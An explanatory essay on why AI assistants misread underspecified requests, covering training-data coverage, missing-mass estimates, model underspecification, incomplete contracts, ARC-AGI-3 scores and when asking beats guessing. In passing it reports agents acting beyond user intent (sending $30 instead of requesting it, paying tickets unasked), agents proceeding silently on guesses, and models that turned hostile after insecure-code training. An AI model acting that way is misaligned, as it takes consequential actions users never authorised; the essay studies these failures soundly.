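# Gaps in training data and how AI systems misread what people ask

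## The claim, its terms and where it comes from

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude take requests in ordinary language, and people often leave out something the assistant needs to know. Suppose a manager types "send the report to the team" to an assistant that has access to the company's email and files. The files include a draft of the report from Monday and a final version from Thursday. "The team" could mean the manager's four direct reports or the forty people on the project mailing list, some of whom work for the client. The manager didn't say which version to send or who should get it, most likely because it didn't occur to them that either was unclear.

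The assistant can pick a version and a list, send the email and report that the job is done. It can do the same and add that it took "the team" to mean the direct reports. Or it can ask before sending anything. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of AI agents that carry out research for a user, sorts responses to incomplete queries in the same way. For every agent in the study, the most common response was to go ahead without any sign that it had noticed the gap. A wrong guess about a research question makes the answer less useful, while a wrong guess here may send the client a rough draft.

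People often explain such mistakes by saying that AI systems learn from data, no dataset contains every situation, and a system will therefore misunderstand what people want in unfamiliar situations. Parts of this explanation are right, but identifying them takes some knowledge of how the systems work.

### How a model turns a request into a response

These assistants are large language models, which developers build in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict how a text continues, using a very large corpus of books, news articles, code and forum conversations. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that accurate prediction takes more than memorized phrases. To continue a worked solution to 347 × 28, a model needs to know how to do long multiplication.

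Developers then train the model further on dialogues between a user and an assistant, adjusting its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to bring the assistant's replies closer to what the developers want. Much of this is preference training, which rewards the responses that people rate more highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) introduces the main method, which has the same name. People compare responses to the same request and mark the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such comparisons to give any response a score. Developers then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. The score is only a proxy for the real objective, as Lambert notes, and the preference data are noisy, so a high score does not guarantee that a response served the person who asked.

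Software places the manager's request in the user's turn of a dialogue that also includes any earlier messages and any instructions from the company that runs the assistant. The model generates the assistant's turn as a continuation of that text. An agent is a system that carries out a task in many steps with tools such as files, browsers or code. It repeats this process in a loop, in which the model proposes an action, a tool executes it, and the model continues from the text with the result added.

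This procedure does not check whether the request was complete. A clarifying question, which the model asks before acting to find out what the user meant, is one possible continuation among many, and it appears if training has made it likely in that context. Developers can add a separate check. She, Liang and Kang (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, built a monitor that checks each action an agent proposes for a justification in the request, the tool documentation or the history so far.

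### What the terms mean

The *coverage gap* is the difference between the situations represented in a model's training data and those in which it is used. The manager's folder and mailing list, as they are now, are almost certainly not in any model's training data.

An *underspecified request* leaves out information needed to know what the person wants. An *ambiguous request* has wording that can be read in more than one way. The terms overlap, and researchers distinguish them differently. She and colleagues treat ambiguity as a property of language, and underspecification as a property of the request together with its context. By their definition, "send the report to the team" is fully specified in a company with one report and one mailing list. Underspecified requests are hard to count in transcripts because nobody can identify them from the words alone.

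*Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) uses "underspecified" more broadly, to include ambiguity. Its taxonomy has separate categories for questions with a missing component, words or references that could point to several things, and expressions whose general meaning is clear but whose exact interpretation varies with perspective or level of detail. The question in the title has at least two of these problems. Several sports leagues are called "championship", and "richest" could refer to a club's yearly revenue or its owner's fortune.

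Leaving things out of a request is normal and usually harmless. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) borrows Jorge Luis Borges's story of an empire whose cartographers made a map as large as the empire, which made it useless. Similarly, a request that specified every detail of a picture would have to be as large as the picture. A good request states what matters and leaves the rest open. People go wrong when they omit a detail that matters, often because it seems too obvious to mention. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (Abbaschian, 2026) imagines a head of state who tells an assistant to write to the defence ministry but doesn't specify whether the ministry should prepare an action or carry it out. The assistant chooses the more consequential reading,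 and the letter doesn't show that the instruction could have been read another way.

A *default reading* is the interpretation a model adopts when a request leaves its meaning open, based on patterns learned in training. Defaults are mostly a good thing. In *Claude's Constitution*, the document Anthropic uses to shape the behaviour of its Claude models, Askell and Carlsmith want requests "interpreted neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may well want several to choose from, and someone who wants help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want its content rewritten. An assistant that checked every point like this would be tiresome, and the document lists needless clarifying questions on simple tasks as a fault to avoid.

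A model's default interpretation of a request causes problems when it is wrong and nothing reveals the error. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) examines a method in which a coding model writes several programs for the same task and bases its clarifying questions on differences in how they behave. If the model settles on a single wrong interpretation, the programs don't differ in behaviour, so the user is asked nothing and the model returns the wrong program with full confidence.

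### The claim in two steps

The claim is that models misread people because training data cannot contain every situation. The premise about data is hard to dispute. She et al. argue that training can improve an agent's general behaviour but cannot cover the full range of tools, environments and tasks it will meet in use.

The claim's weak point is the word "so", partly because a model may correctly handle cases unlike any in its training data. This is called generalisation, and language models do a great deal of it. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment by Berglund and colleagues (2023), who trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. They gave it no examples of Pangolin doing so, but it responded in German when they told it to respond as Pangolin. Anthropic found that training a model on a small set of chats in which it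 advises a user about an ethical dilemma reduced its rate of misconduct to zero in tests where the model itself faced a dilemma while using tools. The training set contained no tool use.

What a model learns can also generalize in unwelcome ways. Marks and colleagues discuss models that learned to write insecure code in response to simple programming tasks and then, in unrelated conversations, expressed a wish to harm people. So a coverage gap does not determine whether a model will do well or badly in a new situation. Askell and Carlsmith start from much the same premise as the claim, that rules often fail to anticipate every situation, and conclude that developers should cultivate judgment that can adapt to new ones.

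The "so" is also a problem because a request can be unclear no matter how much training data there was. Pranav M R and colleagues consider a user who asks for an image of a family having breakfast. The user might want it for a furniture catalogue, in which case the table matters more than the food. An image model may have been trained on thousands of images each of oak and pine tables and be able to draw both equally well, but that skill doesn't help determine which one this user needs.

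Suppose that of every hundred managers who type "send the report to the team" in exactly this setting, seventy mean their direct reports and thirty mean the mailing list. A model trained on these cases can learn at most the seventy-thirty split. If it has to act without asking, and both mistakes are equally bad, its best policy is to email the direct reports every time, which will be wrong for thirty managers in a hundred. More data of this kind would make its estimate of the split more accurate but wouldn't reduce those errors. To do better, the model needs information about the particular manager, such as last month's email or the answer to a question.

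Gaps in data do cause some misreadings. When a nurse on a British ward writes "NBM from midnight", any colleague would know that the patient should have nothing by mouth from then on. A model that had never seen the abbreviation might misread it, and training on a modest number of ward notes would fix that. Gaps can also make a model's default reading of an ambiguous phrase less accurate. If "the team" nearly always means the mailing list in firms like the manager's, but the training data include few such firms, the model will tend to choose the wrong reading. More data from those firms would improve its guess, but it would still be guessing.

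### The attribution to Floridi

The claim sometimes comes with a citation to Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018), but *AI4People* does not argue that incomplete data lead machines to misread requests. The paper is a programme for a "Good AI Society", with five ethical principles (beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy, justice and explicability) and 20 recommendations, mostly for European policy makers. Three passages come near the subject. The first reports a warning about bias in the datasets used to train AI systems, from the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, an advisory body to the European Commission, but the warning concerns fairness. The second mentions "the unpredicted behaviour of machines" as a possible source of harm, without tracing that behaviour to training data. The third, a recommendation about regulation, asks for a framework of principles for urgent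 or unanticipated problems, and concerns laws that fail to foresee events. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* reasonably cites the paper as early work on the impact of AI on society. Floridi's idea of fitting the environment to the machine, from his other work, is more relevant to the claim.

### Misreading and its look-alikes

Abbaschian defines a misunderstanding as a divergence between the meaning a speaker sought to communicate, $M$, and the meaning the listener reconstructed, $\hat{M}$. It counts when the distance between them reaches a threshold:

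$$d(M, \hat{M}) \geq \tau$$

The divergence counts as a misunderstanding if it would lead the listener to act differently from how the speaker wanted, or to draw a different conclusion, whether or not anyone notices. An ambiguous message alone is not a misunderstanding on this definition, because the listener may pick the right reading. If the manager's assistant guesses correctly, there is no misunderstanding, even though the request was unclear.

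Several other errors look much the same to the person affected. If the manager had written "send Thursday's version to my four direct reports only", and the assistant had understood this but emailed the whole list anyway, it would have disobeyed. Abbaschian makes the same distinction for communication between people, excluding cases where the listener understands a message and then rejects it. If the assistant reports that all four have opened the email when it has no way of knowing, it has invented a fact. If it has the right file and the right names but cannot work the mail program, it lacks the skill.

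She and colleagues describe two cases that they class as misalignment, meaning action that departs from the user's intent. In one, a user asks an agent to request $30 from someone, and the agent sends that person $30. In the other, a user tells the agent to "handle" a request, and it pays overdue tickets. The user might have wanted it to pay, to refuse or just to pass on the news. The first instruction was clear, so only the agent in the ticket case was filling in something the request left out. Better training on payment tools could fix the $30 error without helping the agent understand what "handle" meant.

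In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) sorted conversations with Claude by the source of friction, which they define as anything that slows a user's progress towards a goal. They label underspecified requests, misinterpretation, hallucination (invented facts) and limits of capability separately, but the most common pattern combined the first two. In 42% of the conversations with friction, a user left something out and the model then misread the request.

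One way to test for a misreading is to supply the missing words and try again. If the right file now reaches the right people, the original failure was probably a misreading. If not, the cause probably lies elsewhere. The test can mislead because a model's output varies between attempts and a longer request may help in other ways. An analyst can't run the test on past conversations, and has to infer what people meant from what they did afterwards, such as correcting the model. This method misses any misreading that nobody noticed.

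### What each kind of evidence can show

Formal arguments can show that any finite dataset leaves something out and that some requests stay ambiguous however good the model is, but not how often either matters in practice. Studies of training data show what a model had the chance to learn, such as how often the assistant in its example dialogues asks a question, but they rarely trace a particular error to a gap in the data.

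Controlled experiments come closest to showing cause. Researchers take a complete request, delete a detail and compare the results, much as Pranav M R and colleagues do with detailed descriptions of images. But the researchers, or a model working for them, choose what to delete, and real people may leave out different things. Records of real use contain the omissions people actually make, but researchers have to work out what each person wanted, and they often use another model to do it. Incident reports and surveys are the best evidence of how much harm misreadings do, but they don't reliably show how often misreadings happen, because people report only the ones they notice, and mostly those that harmed them.

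## Why no set of training data covers every situation

### Counting combinations

The simplest argument that training data must leave some situations out is arithmetic. The right response to the manager's request, "send the report to the team", could depend on whether there is more than one version of the report, whether the mailing list includes a client, and whether anyone has marked the file confidential. These are yes-or-no questions, and if the answers are independent, each new question doubles the number of possible situations. Twenty questions give $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ situations, and forty give about 1.1 trillion, so a dataset with one example of each would need over a trillion examples for this request alone.

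The arithmetic is correct, but a learner may need far fewer examples than there are combinations. Many combinations never occur, because circumstances in an office tend to occur together. More importantly, a learner doesn't need to see every combination if the right response depends on the circumstances in a simple way. Suppose the assistant should hold the email back exactly when one particular circumstance of the twenty is present. Five well-chosen examples are enough to identify that circumstance. Five examples allow 32 patterns of present or absent, so each of the twenty circumstances can have its own pattern, and the correct responses will match the pattern of the one that matters.

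Suppose instead that a separate coin toss had decided the right response for each combination. An assistant that had learned a million of the 1,048,576 answers would know nothing about the other 48,576. Real offices are much closer to the simple case, since new employees can handle combinations they haven't seen before. So with this many combinations, some examples will be missing, but the gaps matter less the more the cases resemble each other.

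### The long tail

Counting also treats a situation that comes up daily and one that comes up once a century as equals. What a developer would like to know is how often the next request will be of a kind the data don't contain. This probability is the *missing mass*, and there is a surprisingly easy way to estimate it, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised during their wartime codebreaking. If the data contain $N$ cases, and $N_1$ is the number of kinds that appear exactly once, then

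$$\text{missing mass} \approx \frac{N_1}{N}$$

The chance that the next request will be of a kind not yet seen is about $N_1/N$, where $N$ is the number of requests collected so far and $N_1$ is the number of singletons, requests that are the only example of their kind. A request picked at random from the collection has no match among the other $N-1$ with probability $N_1/N$. The next request to arrive is in almost the same position, except that it is compared with all $N$. If kind $i$ has probability $p_i$, the expected number of singletons is $\sum_i N p_i (1-p_i)^{N-1}$. Dividing by $N$ gives exactly the expected missing mass, the total probability of unseen kinds, after $N-1$ requests.

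If a log of 1,000,000 requests contains 300,000 that are each the only one of their kind, there is about a 30% chance that the next request will be of a new kind. Such a log has a *long tail* of many kinds of situation that are each rare but together make up a large share of use.

Adding training data only slowly reduces the chance that the next request is of a new kind. Suppose the number of distinct kinds of request in a data set of $N$ requests grows in proportion to $N^{0.6}$, much as vocabulary grows with the size of a large text collection. The chance that the next request is of a new kind is the slope of that curve, which is proportional to $N^{-0.4}$. Ten times as much data therefore multiplies that chance by $10^{-0.4}$, or about 0.4.

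| Requests in the log | Chance that the next is of a new kind | Kinds seen exactly once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 30% | 300,000 |
| 10 million | 12% | 1.2 million |
| 100 million | 4.8% | 4.8 million |
| 1 billion | 1.9% | 19 million |

Getting down to 1% would take about five billion requests. The number of kinds of request with only one example also rises as the dataset grows, so a larger dataset includes more situations for which it has almost no evidence.

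The exponent of 0.6 is an assumption, and a smaller one would make the tail shrink faster. A bigger difficulty is deciding how broad a "kind" of request should be. If the kinds are as broad as "emails" and "recipes", there are no singletons and the missing mass is zero, but if they are narrow enough to include the names of everyone on the mailing list, nearly every request is a singleton and the missing mass is close to 100%. It would be sensible to group requests that can be handled in the same way, but this requires already knowing which responses are right. A figure like 30% therefore depends on both the log and how its requests are sorted. It also isn't an error rate, although Kalai and colleagues (2025) use the same singleton count in a lower bound on how often a pretrained model will guess wrongly about rare facts.

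### Many models fit the same data

Training data can also fail to determine what a model should do in cases the data don't contain. If a dataset leaves out ten yes-or-no cases, training has to end with one of $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ rules that agree on everything in the data but differ from one another on at least one of the missing cases.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, studied how this works out in practice. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do about equally well on test data of the same sort as the training data. (This is a different use of the word from an underspecified *request*. Here the data leave the model open, whatever the user types.)

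Their clearest example is an epidemic. In a standard model of infection, $\beta$ is the rate at which the disease passes from person to person and $D$ is how long someone stays infectious. Early on, when nearly everybody is still susceptible, the number of infections grows at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, and the early data reveal only that difference. For example, $\beta = 0.3$ per day with $D = 10$ days and $\beta = 0.7$ per day with $D = 2$ days both give growth of 0.2 per day, so they fit the first weeks equally well. But in the first case about 30% of the population is infected at the peak, and in the second about 4.5%. Finding out how long patients stay infectious will help distinguish the two cases, whereas counting the early infections more carefully won't.

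D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image-recognition model on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed. The copies were almost equally accurate, at about 76%. On average, two copies gave different labels to 16% of photographs from ImageNet and 51% of those from ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings and positions.

That comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect. ObjectNet shares only some of ImageNet's categories, and the copies' answers already differed 24.5% of the time on ImageNet photographs from those categories. Accuracy on ObjectNet was also just 26%, and models that are mostly wrong can make many different mistakes. A test with pixelated images is more convincing because the copies' accuracy varied about twenty times as much on them as on ordinary photographs. A developer who picked a copy by its ordinary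 test score could not have known how well it would handle pixelated images.

An experiment with BERT, an early language model, is a closer example of misreading. D'Amour and colleagues produced 100 versions that decide which of two people a pronoun refers to, again changing only the random seeds. All scored between 96.0% and 96.5% on the usual test. The researchers then gave them sentences in which one of the two people was identified by profession. The wording settled who the pronoun meant, but a model could also rely on whether men or women usually do that job. The correlation between a version's gender leanings and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, so versions with nearly the same score had learned different default readings.

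These are older models, each trained for a narrow task. Today's assistants learn from a far wider range of text, so fewer requests fall outside it. Scale also helped in the image study. Copies of a larger model with much more pretraining disagreed on 25% of ObjectNet photographs, about half the rate for the smaller model but still well above the 9% for ImageNet photographs in the same categories. To narrow the choice between candidate models, a developer needs data on which they would behave differently, and can only collect it after working out what the candidates might be.

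### The world moves after the data are collected

The Good-Turing estimate assumes that future requests come from the same source as past ones, which doesn't stay true for long. Developers gather data, train a model and release it, and people then use it for months while new products, laws, colleagues and slang appear.

The meaning of a phrase can change over time. In English football, "the First Division" was the top tier until 1992, then the second tier until 2004, when it became the Championship. A model trained only on text from before 1992 would misread a question about the First Division from 1993, and more text from the same years would only make it more confident. Changes in equipment can cause problems too. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease and tested them on images from a type of camera not in the training data. The copies' performance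 varied more on those images than on the standard test, and any clinic that buys a new camera may face the same problem.

An assistant with search tools can partly make up for this. It can look up the current league table, or check the staff directory and find that someone joined the manager's team last week. But this only helps if the model searches, and it may not do so when a phrase has gained a second meaning since training, because the phrase still seems familiar.

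### Words and instructions run out

Somebody could in principle have recorded the missing facts discussed so far, but some gaps can't be filled in advance because the fact doesn't exist until the case comes up.

In 1945 the philosopher Friedrich Waismann called one source of these gaps *open texture*. People use the word "cat" without difficulty, but their usage doesn't settle what to call a creature that looks and behaves like a cat and then grows to a gigantic size. Waismann distinguished this from vagueness. "Heap" is vague because people often hesitate over small heaps, whereas "cat" works well until a case arises that nobody had considered. A more careful definition can cover the giant cat, but not every other odd case that might arise.

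The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made a similar point about rules in *The Concept of Law* (1961). A rule that bans vehicles from a park plainly covers an ordinary car, but it's unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. Hart gave two reasons why rules leave such questions open. The first is that lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts. The second is that their aim is unsettled in the cases they didn't foresee. They wanted a quiet park, but they had never weighed quiet against children's fun.

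The second reason is that some requests are ambiguous in ways that more data can't resolve. Suppose a manager's request mentions "the team", and a contractor started on Tuesday for two weeks. The manager may never have considered whether "the team" includes the contractor. If so, the answer isn't in last month's email or anywhere else, and somebody has to decide. A human assistant would have the same problem. Such cases are fairly rare, because it is usually clear what a request covers.

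Economists describe a similar problem with contracts. A complete contract would state what each side must do in every possible state of the world, and nobody writes one. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a deal to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The deal seems complete, but it leaves out exceptions the parties presumably intend, such as no delivery if a hurricane destroys the crop and no payment if the peas are rotten. People leave terms out because they didn't think of them, because thinking and drafting take effort, or because a court couldn't verify them. Sometimes they deliberately leave a matter to settle later, when they expect to know more.

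Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that a reward function, the rule that scores an AI system's actions during training, can't cover every situation, just as a contract can't. They describe designers' mistakes in specifying rewards as "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the point to language models, for which a complete contract would need the right reward for every possible pair of input and output.

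Contracts are always incomplete, but they work because people understand their implied terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield illustrate this with a case from Amodei and colleagues, in which a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room. Later, someone puts a vase in its path. The robot earns rewards for boxes and loses nothing for breakages, so it knocks the vase over. A human worker whose contract mentions only boxes would walk around it. The worker knows the implied terms come from law, custom and the prospect of an angry employer, and can work out what they require in a case nobody wrote down.

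In "Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment," Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield argue that writing every relevant norm into a machine is as impossible as writing a contract that covers every situation, because the right answer varies so much with the setting. If a robot is carrying boxes of equipment for trauma patients, nobody cares whether it breaks a vase on the way. If the vase is sacred to those patients, they may care a great deal. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that the machine must be able to consult the norms around it, as a human worker does.

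Their contrast between robot and worker was starker in 2018 than it is now. The robot had a reward for moving boxes and no other information about people. A language model has learned from an enormous amount of writing by and about people, much of it about what employers, customers and neighbours expect of each other. It can therefore fill in many implied terms, even for a vase it has never come across.

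### Learning a rule instead of the cases

A model that has learned long multiplication doesn't need an example of each of the 81,000 ways to multiply a three-digit number by a two-digit one. When a model learns a rule like this, gaps in its data may not matter.

Even millions of chess games contain only a tiny fraction of the possible positions. *What the Near Future of Artificial Intelligence Could Be* (Floridi, 2019) describes AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that received the rules of chess but no human games. It played 44 million games against itself in nine hours and became the strongest player in the world. In a typical new game, AlphaZero still soon reaches a position it has never seen, and it plays that position well too.

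Chess has fixed rules, which the system had from the start. A harder test of the reply would put a model in an unfamiliar situation without giving it the rules. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, built such a test and described it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The test consists of small games on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. The player has a few keys and, in some games, can click on a cell. The prompt tells the model that it is playing a game and should win, but doesn't explain how the game works or what counts as winning. The model has to find out by acting and watching what changes.

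To make the games novel, the designers avoided making them resemble existing video games and excluded letters, numbers and cultural symbols. They also compared the games with each other. Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half the combined length of two separate solutions. The official scores come from private games that deliberately differ from the public examples. Ten members of the public tried each game, and at least two had to complete it the first time they encountered it.

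In March 2026 the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3. The scoring is severe, since a model that needs ten times as many actions as the human baseline gets only 1% for the level, but this was still a failure. Scores then rose quickly. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup in September and 99.9% on an adapted one, where it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% on the standard setup in November, according to an ARC Prize figure quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that it was also the first model to reach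 100%, though Faisal (2026) notes in *ARC Prize 2026* that this took the adapted setup.

With the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from turn to turn and condenses the history when it gets long. OpenAI had tried these two settings in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The settings added nothing to what the model had learned in training, so many of the failures on unfamiliar games came from forgetting what had happened earlier in the game, not from gaps in the training data.

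The ARC Prize Foundation thinks the high scores may come from coverage after all. A developer can have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning, until the training set covers that type of puzzle densely. The foundation believes something like this happened, deliberately or not, with the two earlier versions of its test. When Gemini 3 was given grids of bare numbers, it called 3 green and 6 magenta in its reasoning. Those are the colours that the ARC puzzles assign to these numbers, and the prompt hadn't mentioned them.

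Practice on similar games may well have contributed to the rise in 2026 too. But the private games are designed to differ from the public ones. If practice on some games improves performance on games with different mechanics, the models are generalising, though less broadly than the headline suggests. That would be unexpected if models could only handle situations in their training data.

It is less clear how far this extends beyond games. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls the system impressive but says nobody knows how robust the ability is, and suspects there will be many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. ARC Prize itself notes that the games have deterministic mechanics and closed-ended goals.

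Misread requests also differ from ARC-AGI-3 in the feedback a model gets. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* lists ambiguity among the test's demands, and the player does start without knowing the goal. But the goal is built into the game, which moves to the next level when the player reaches it, so a model that misunderstands can try something else. An assistant that emails the wrong version of a report gets no such signal, because the mail program confirms that the message was sent just as it would for the right version.

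It helps to write the overall error rate as a sum. If $m$ is the missing mass,

$$P(\text{error}) = m \cdot P(\text{error} \mid \text{new kind}) + (1-m) \cdot P(\text{error} \mid \text{familiar kind})$$

Suppose a model errs on 2% of familiar requests in the log with $m = 30\%$. If it generalises well and errs on 5% of new ones, its overall error rate is 2.9%. If it errs on half of the new ones, the rate is 16.4%. The arguments about coverage show that $m$ is above zero for any assistant that takes requests on any subject, but they don't determine the error rate on new kinds of request, which has been falling. A small $m$ doesn't guarantee success either, since a familiar request can be as ambiguous as the manager's.

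### Restricting machines to situations known in advance

If data can't cover every situation, developers can reduce the number of situations a system has to handle. Floridi calls shaping an environment to suit a machine's limited abilities *enveloping*. The term comes from robotics, where a robot's envelope is the space within which it can work. A dishwasher, for example, is a waterproof box that people load in the way it requires, rather than a humanoid robot that washes dishes at the sink. Floridi expects a driverless shuttle to work at an airport, where the operator controls nearly everything, but not as the school bus in his village, which has to cope with snow and country roads without a signal.

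Floridi treats this mainly as a forecast about where AI will succeed. Robbins (2019), in *AI and the path to envelopment*, makes it a condition for using a system at all. Before relying on a machine whose reasoning is opaque, people should know its training data, its possible inputs and outputs, its function and its boundaries. A program that classifies photographs of moles as malignant or benign can meet this condition even if nobody can explain its verdicts. Robbins also allows for machines that meet new situations, provided their outputs are harmless, as with AlphaGo, which can only make legal moves in Go.

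Digital assistants fail Robbins's condition. He discusses an Amazon Echo that in 2018 recorded a couple's private conversation and sent it to one of the husband's employees, after misinterpreting their speech as a series of commands. Amazon's explanation gave owners little idea how to prevent a repeat, because they didn't know which sounds could trigger which actions. Robbins accepts that his condition would rule out general-purpose AI. In 2019 he could treat this as no great loss, and he compared the ethics of such systems to the ethics of eating unicorn meat. General-purpose assistants are now ordinary products, so applying the condition would mean giving up much more than it seemed to then.

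An enveloped version of the manager's request could be a form with one menu for the version of the report and another for the recipients. The form would remove the ambiguity by making the manager choose. But somebody would have to design a form in advance for every task, and people turn to an assistant largely because they can ask for things that no one has built a form for. Knowing each component well doesn't solve this either. Robbins observes that every part of a driverless car may be enveloped while the car as a whole is not. The same is true of an agent with a simple tool for listing files and another for sending mail, because the difficulty is choosing which file to send to whom.

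A developer can still restrict the output, as with AlphaGo. An assistant that may write emails but not send them can take requests on any subject, and its worst mistake with the report is a bad unsent draft. It will pick the wrong list just as often as before, but the manager has a chance to notice if they check every email.

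## How a model picks a reading, and when asking beats guessing

### Why people leave things out

People who write requests like "send the report to the team" usually leave out details because they expect the reader to fill them in, not because they are careless. With a human reader this nearly always works. In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) explained this by a shared assumption that people in a conversation are cooperating towards some purpose, which includes giving as much information as the purpose needs and no more. He compared this to mending a car, where someone who needs four screws expects to be handed four, rather than two or six. Too much detail can also mislead, because the hearer looks for a reason behind it. If a manager wrote "send the report, in English, to the team", a colleague might wonder whether there was a French version.

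Listeners also go beyond the literal words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* gives the example of "Could you close the door?", which people usually answer by closing the door.

How much a speaker can leave out depends on *common ground*, the knowledge and assumptions that two people share and know they share. In *Referring as a collaborative process*, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) watched pairs of students build common ground. The students in each pair sat on either side of a screen, each with the same 12 abstract figures. One described the figures so that the other could put them in the right order, and they did this six times. The describers averaged 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the last. One of them first described a figure as "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front" and by the end called it "the ice skater".

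Someone who was there for the earlier rounds would understand "the ice skater", but a newcomer would have to guess. An assistant in a new conversation is often in the newcomer's position, yet the manager writes to it as they would to a colleague of several years.

Speakers also rely on the hearer to ask about anything unclear. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, argue that people try to minimise their combined work, and that saying something rough and sorting out problems afterwards is often less work than finding the right words first. People aim only for understanding "sufficient for current purposes", and they take it as evidence of understanding when the other person carries on appropriately. So an assistant that picks a reading and gets on with the job gives the manager the usual sign that it has understood, even if it has misread the request.

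### Interpretation as inference

Suppose the same manager now types "make slides from the report for Friday's review". There are two reviews on Friday, one with the manager's team and one with the client, and they need quite different slides. Bayes' rule describes how to work out which one the manager means:

$$P(\text{intent} \mid \text{request, context}) \propto P(\text{request} \mid \text{intent, context}) \times P(\text{intent} \mid \text{context})$$

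The last term, the prior, is how likely each intent was before the manager typed anything, given context such as the calendar and earlier messages. The term before it, the likelihood, is how likely someone with that intent is to use these words. The probability of each intent given these words is the product of the two terms, scaled so that the probabilities of all the intents add up to 1.

Suppose managers in this position want slides for the team's review twice as often as for the client's, so the priors are 2/3 and 1/3. Someone who means the team's review would word the request this way 60% of the time. Someone who means the client's would do so only 30% of the time, because a cooperative speaker who means the less obvious meeting will usually name it. Multiplying the priors by these rates gives 0.4 and 0.1, so after normalizing, the probabilities are 0.8 for the team's review and 0.2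 for the client's. The fact that the manager didn't mention the client is therefore part of the evidence for the team's review.

Both terms depend on training and on the conversation. Training gives a model general knowledge of what managers want slides for and how they phrase such requests. The conversation supplies the particulars, such as the calendar entries, last month's slides, or this manager's habit of calling every meeting a review. When it supplies few, the choice of reading depends almost entirely on training.

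A language model normally generates a continuation without working through this formula, which is a standard for judging the interpretation behind that continuation. But some researchers have built systems that explicitly do something like the calculation. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) have a language model propose several possible intents in plain words and then score how well each fits the conversation. They avoid the model's raw word probabilities, which often change with irrelevant features such as typos and text length. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) also treats clarification as Bayesian updating, in which the user's answer shifts the probabilities of the possible goals.

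A system like this can only weigh the intents on its list. In one set of tests, REVOIR, the system built by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, used five at a time. If the right intent isn't on the list, the probabilities of the listed intents still add up to 1, so the system may give a very high probability to a wrong reading until a later message leads it to revise the list.

### The rule for asking

Asking costs the manager something too. Suppose it takes them 2 minutes to read a question, answer it and get back to what they were doing. A wrong guess costs them 30 minutes, because they have to spot the mistake, explain it and check a new set of slides. The assistant should ask when

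$$P(\text{wrong guess}) \times \text{cost of a wrong guess} > \text{cost of asking}$$

The best guess, the team's review, has a 0.2 probability of being wrong. Redoing the slides would take 30 minutes of the manager's time, so guessing wastes 0.2 × 30 = 6 minutes on average. Asking takes 2 minutes, so the assistant should ask. If redoing the slides took only 5 minutes, guessing would waste 1 minute on average, and the assistant should go ahead without asking.

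This way of deciding is much older than language models. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied it to LookOut, a Microsoft program that read incoming email and helped schedule meetings. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something, and could then do nothing, ask, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment. Horvitz gave each option one value for when the user had that goal and another for when they didn't. Choosing the option with the highest expected value produces two thresholds. LookOut does nothing if the probability is below the lower threshold, acts if it is above the upper one, and asks if it is in between.

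The slides also have two thresholds. If a mistake wastes 30 minutes, asking is best when the probability of the team reading is between about 7% and 93%. If it wastes 5 minutes, the range narrows to between 40% and 60%. Below 4 minutes the range disappears, because even tossing a coin between the two readings would waste less than 2 minutes on average.

A question is only worth asking if the answer could change what the assistant does. Asking what time the client's review starts would tell it more about Friday but wouldn't change the slides. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) states formally that a question has no positive value as information if the answer doesn't change the system's beliefs, its permissions, or the value of its later actions.

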